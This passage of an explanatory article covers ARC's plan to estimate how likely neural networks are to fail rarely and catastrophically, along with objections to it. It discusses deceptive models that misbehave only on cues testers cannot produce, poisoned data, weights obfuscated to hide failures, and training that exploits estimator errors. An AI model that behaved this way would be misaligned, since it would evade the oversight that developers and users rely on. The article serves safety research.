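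ARC has usually replied that an estimate only has to reflect what the model itself "knows" about the world. The critic never found a clear definition of what a model "knows", even after working there for more than a year. The reply is also less useful for accidental failures, because a model that becomes erratic after certain insults may not contain any information about how often users will type them.

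Winer's clearer answer is to treat the model and its users differently. Ordinary samples are good enough for learning about users, because nobody has optimized users to look safe. Training has optimized the model to look good, so it needs closer analysis. Winer notes that deliberately poisoned data would be an exception. The samples must still be large enough to show the relevant correlations, and a sample of 10,000 prompts with two examples of each property is too small.

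Another objection is that a model might behave dangerously only when it sees a cue that it can recognize but testers cannot produce. Any distribution the testers build will give that cue almost no probability. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of the dangerous behavior would then be tiny, and training against it would barely affect the behavior. ARC accepts that its current methods would miss such cases, and hopes eventually to build into the estimate whatever the model has learned about the inputs it will encounter. Hilton suggests that testers might define a distribution by a condition, even if they cannot produce any input that meets it, but they would still have to think of the right condition.

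The critic's main doubt is whether good estimates are possible at all. One example is the probability that a chatbot, given ten random words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with one particular threatening sentence. The chatbot could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and if it can search the internet, the probability also depends on what it finds there. ARC only needs estimates good enough to expose deliberate misbehavior, which may be easier than estimating every such probability, although nobody has shown that it is.

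Christiano writes that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. Others at ARC have argued that a working theory of heuristic explanations would probably be useful even if this plan for rare failures does not work.

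### Obfuscated weights and the record of training

Cryptography poses a more basic problem. According to Winer, most cryptographers believe one can scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing one couldn't learn by running it. A neural network is a program, so if its weights took this form, no feasible analysis of the finished network could reveal a rare failure that tests had missed.

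A sound method that could not analyze such a network's weights would return a high upper bound, and a cautious developer would hold the model back. A heuristic method that found no structure pointing to a catastrophe could instead return a very low estimate. This difference is perhaps the best argument for soundness, since the loose bound at least shows that the analysis has failed.

Winer proposes recording structure as training adds it, before anything can hide it. Each time the model learned something, the same information would go into the explanation. If a model learned that a chemical improves refrigerators but damages the ozone layer, the estimator could use this fact even if no human knew it. Building the explanation this way could roughly double the cost of training, which ARC would accept.

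The estimator would also have to divide the model into suitable pieces. Studying one neuron at a time would miss deception, which depends on how neurons work together. Winer therefore wants simple pieces that cannot "conspire", meaning that their contributions to the estimate should be independent. The estimate should also never rely on the assumption that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior.

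Winer illustrates this rule by asking what fraction of the numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. If 600 of 1,000 sampled numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 60%. Winer's estimator counts those 1,000 exactly and treats every other number as a coin flip, so its estimate is about 50.00001%. By the same rule, a thousand clean runs of a model would not count as evidence about any other input. Winer acknowledges that the estimate could still be terrible if the coin-flip assumption were wrong. ARC is betting that there would then be an explanation that corrects it.

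Finding such explanations is the least developed part of the plan. Winer says ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial example, and that continued failure to find good ones would be "a huge red flag". The proposal also offers little help with a finished model whose training nobody recorded or with weights that an attacker altered after training.

### Different uses need different guarantees

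Screening is the easiest use for an estimate. Suppose investigators have time to examine ten of 1,000 models. If the sound upper bounds are close to 1 for every model, they don't help investigators choose. An estimate that ranks most of the dangerous models in the top ten is valuable even if every number is wrong by a factor of a thousand. However, a low estimate doesn't justify skipping other tests, because the method may have ignored the structure that makes a model dangerous.

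Ranking models by how often they fail requires errors that are similar from one model to the next. Estimates that are always a thousand times too low still give the right order. Sound upper bounds can give the wrong order. For example, a model that fails once in a billion runs could have a bound of 0.3, while one that fails once in a thousand has a bound of 0.2. ARC's plan to tell deceptive models from benign ones involves a difficult ranking problem, because the two may differ mainly in structure that an estimate doesn't capture.

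A bound used for training must be tight enough to change when the weights change. An upper bound stuck at 1 gives no direction for improvement, which is one reason to train on an unsound estimate instead. Training can exploit errors in such an estimate, but a developer could reduce this danger by keeping a second estimator, based on different assumptions, out of training. If the first estimate fell and the second did not, training would probably be exploiting the first. This check would fail if both estimators omitted the same factor.

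A release decision depends on the actual size of the risk. At 2.5 billion messages a day, keeping the expected number of catastrophes below one a year requires a failure rate of about 10^-12 per message. A sound upper bound that low would be strong grounds for release if the detector and the input distribution were right. An equally low estimate would be much weaker grounds, especially if the developer had chosen among several estimators or trained against one of them.

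Delaying a release requires less evidence than approving one, because an unnecessary delay does far less harm than a catastrophe. A high estimate can justify further investigation, and a sound lower limit above the acceptable rate proves that the model fails too often. BEAVER can already provide such lower limits for fixed prompts and failures that are not too rare. For approving a model, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio that includes tests requiring fewer resources while research on stronger guarantees continues. Hatfield-Dodds also favors a portfolio, with verification as one part.
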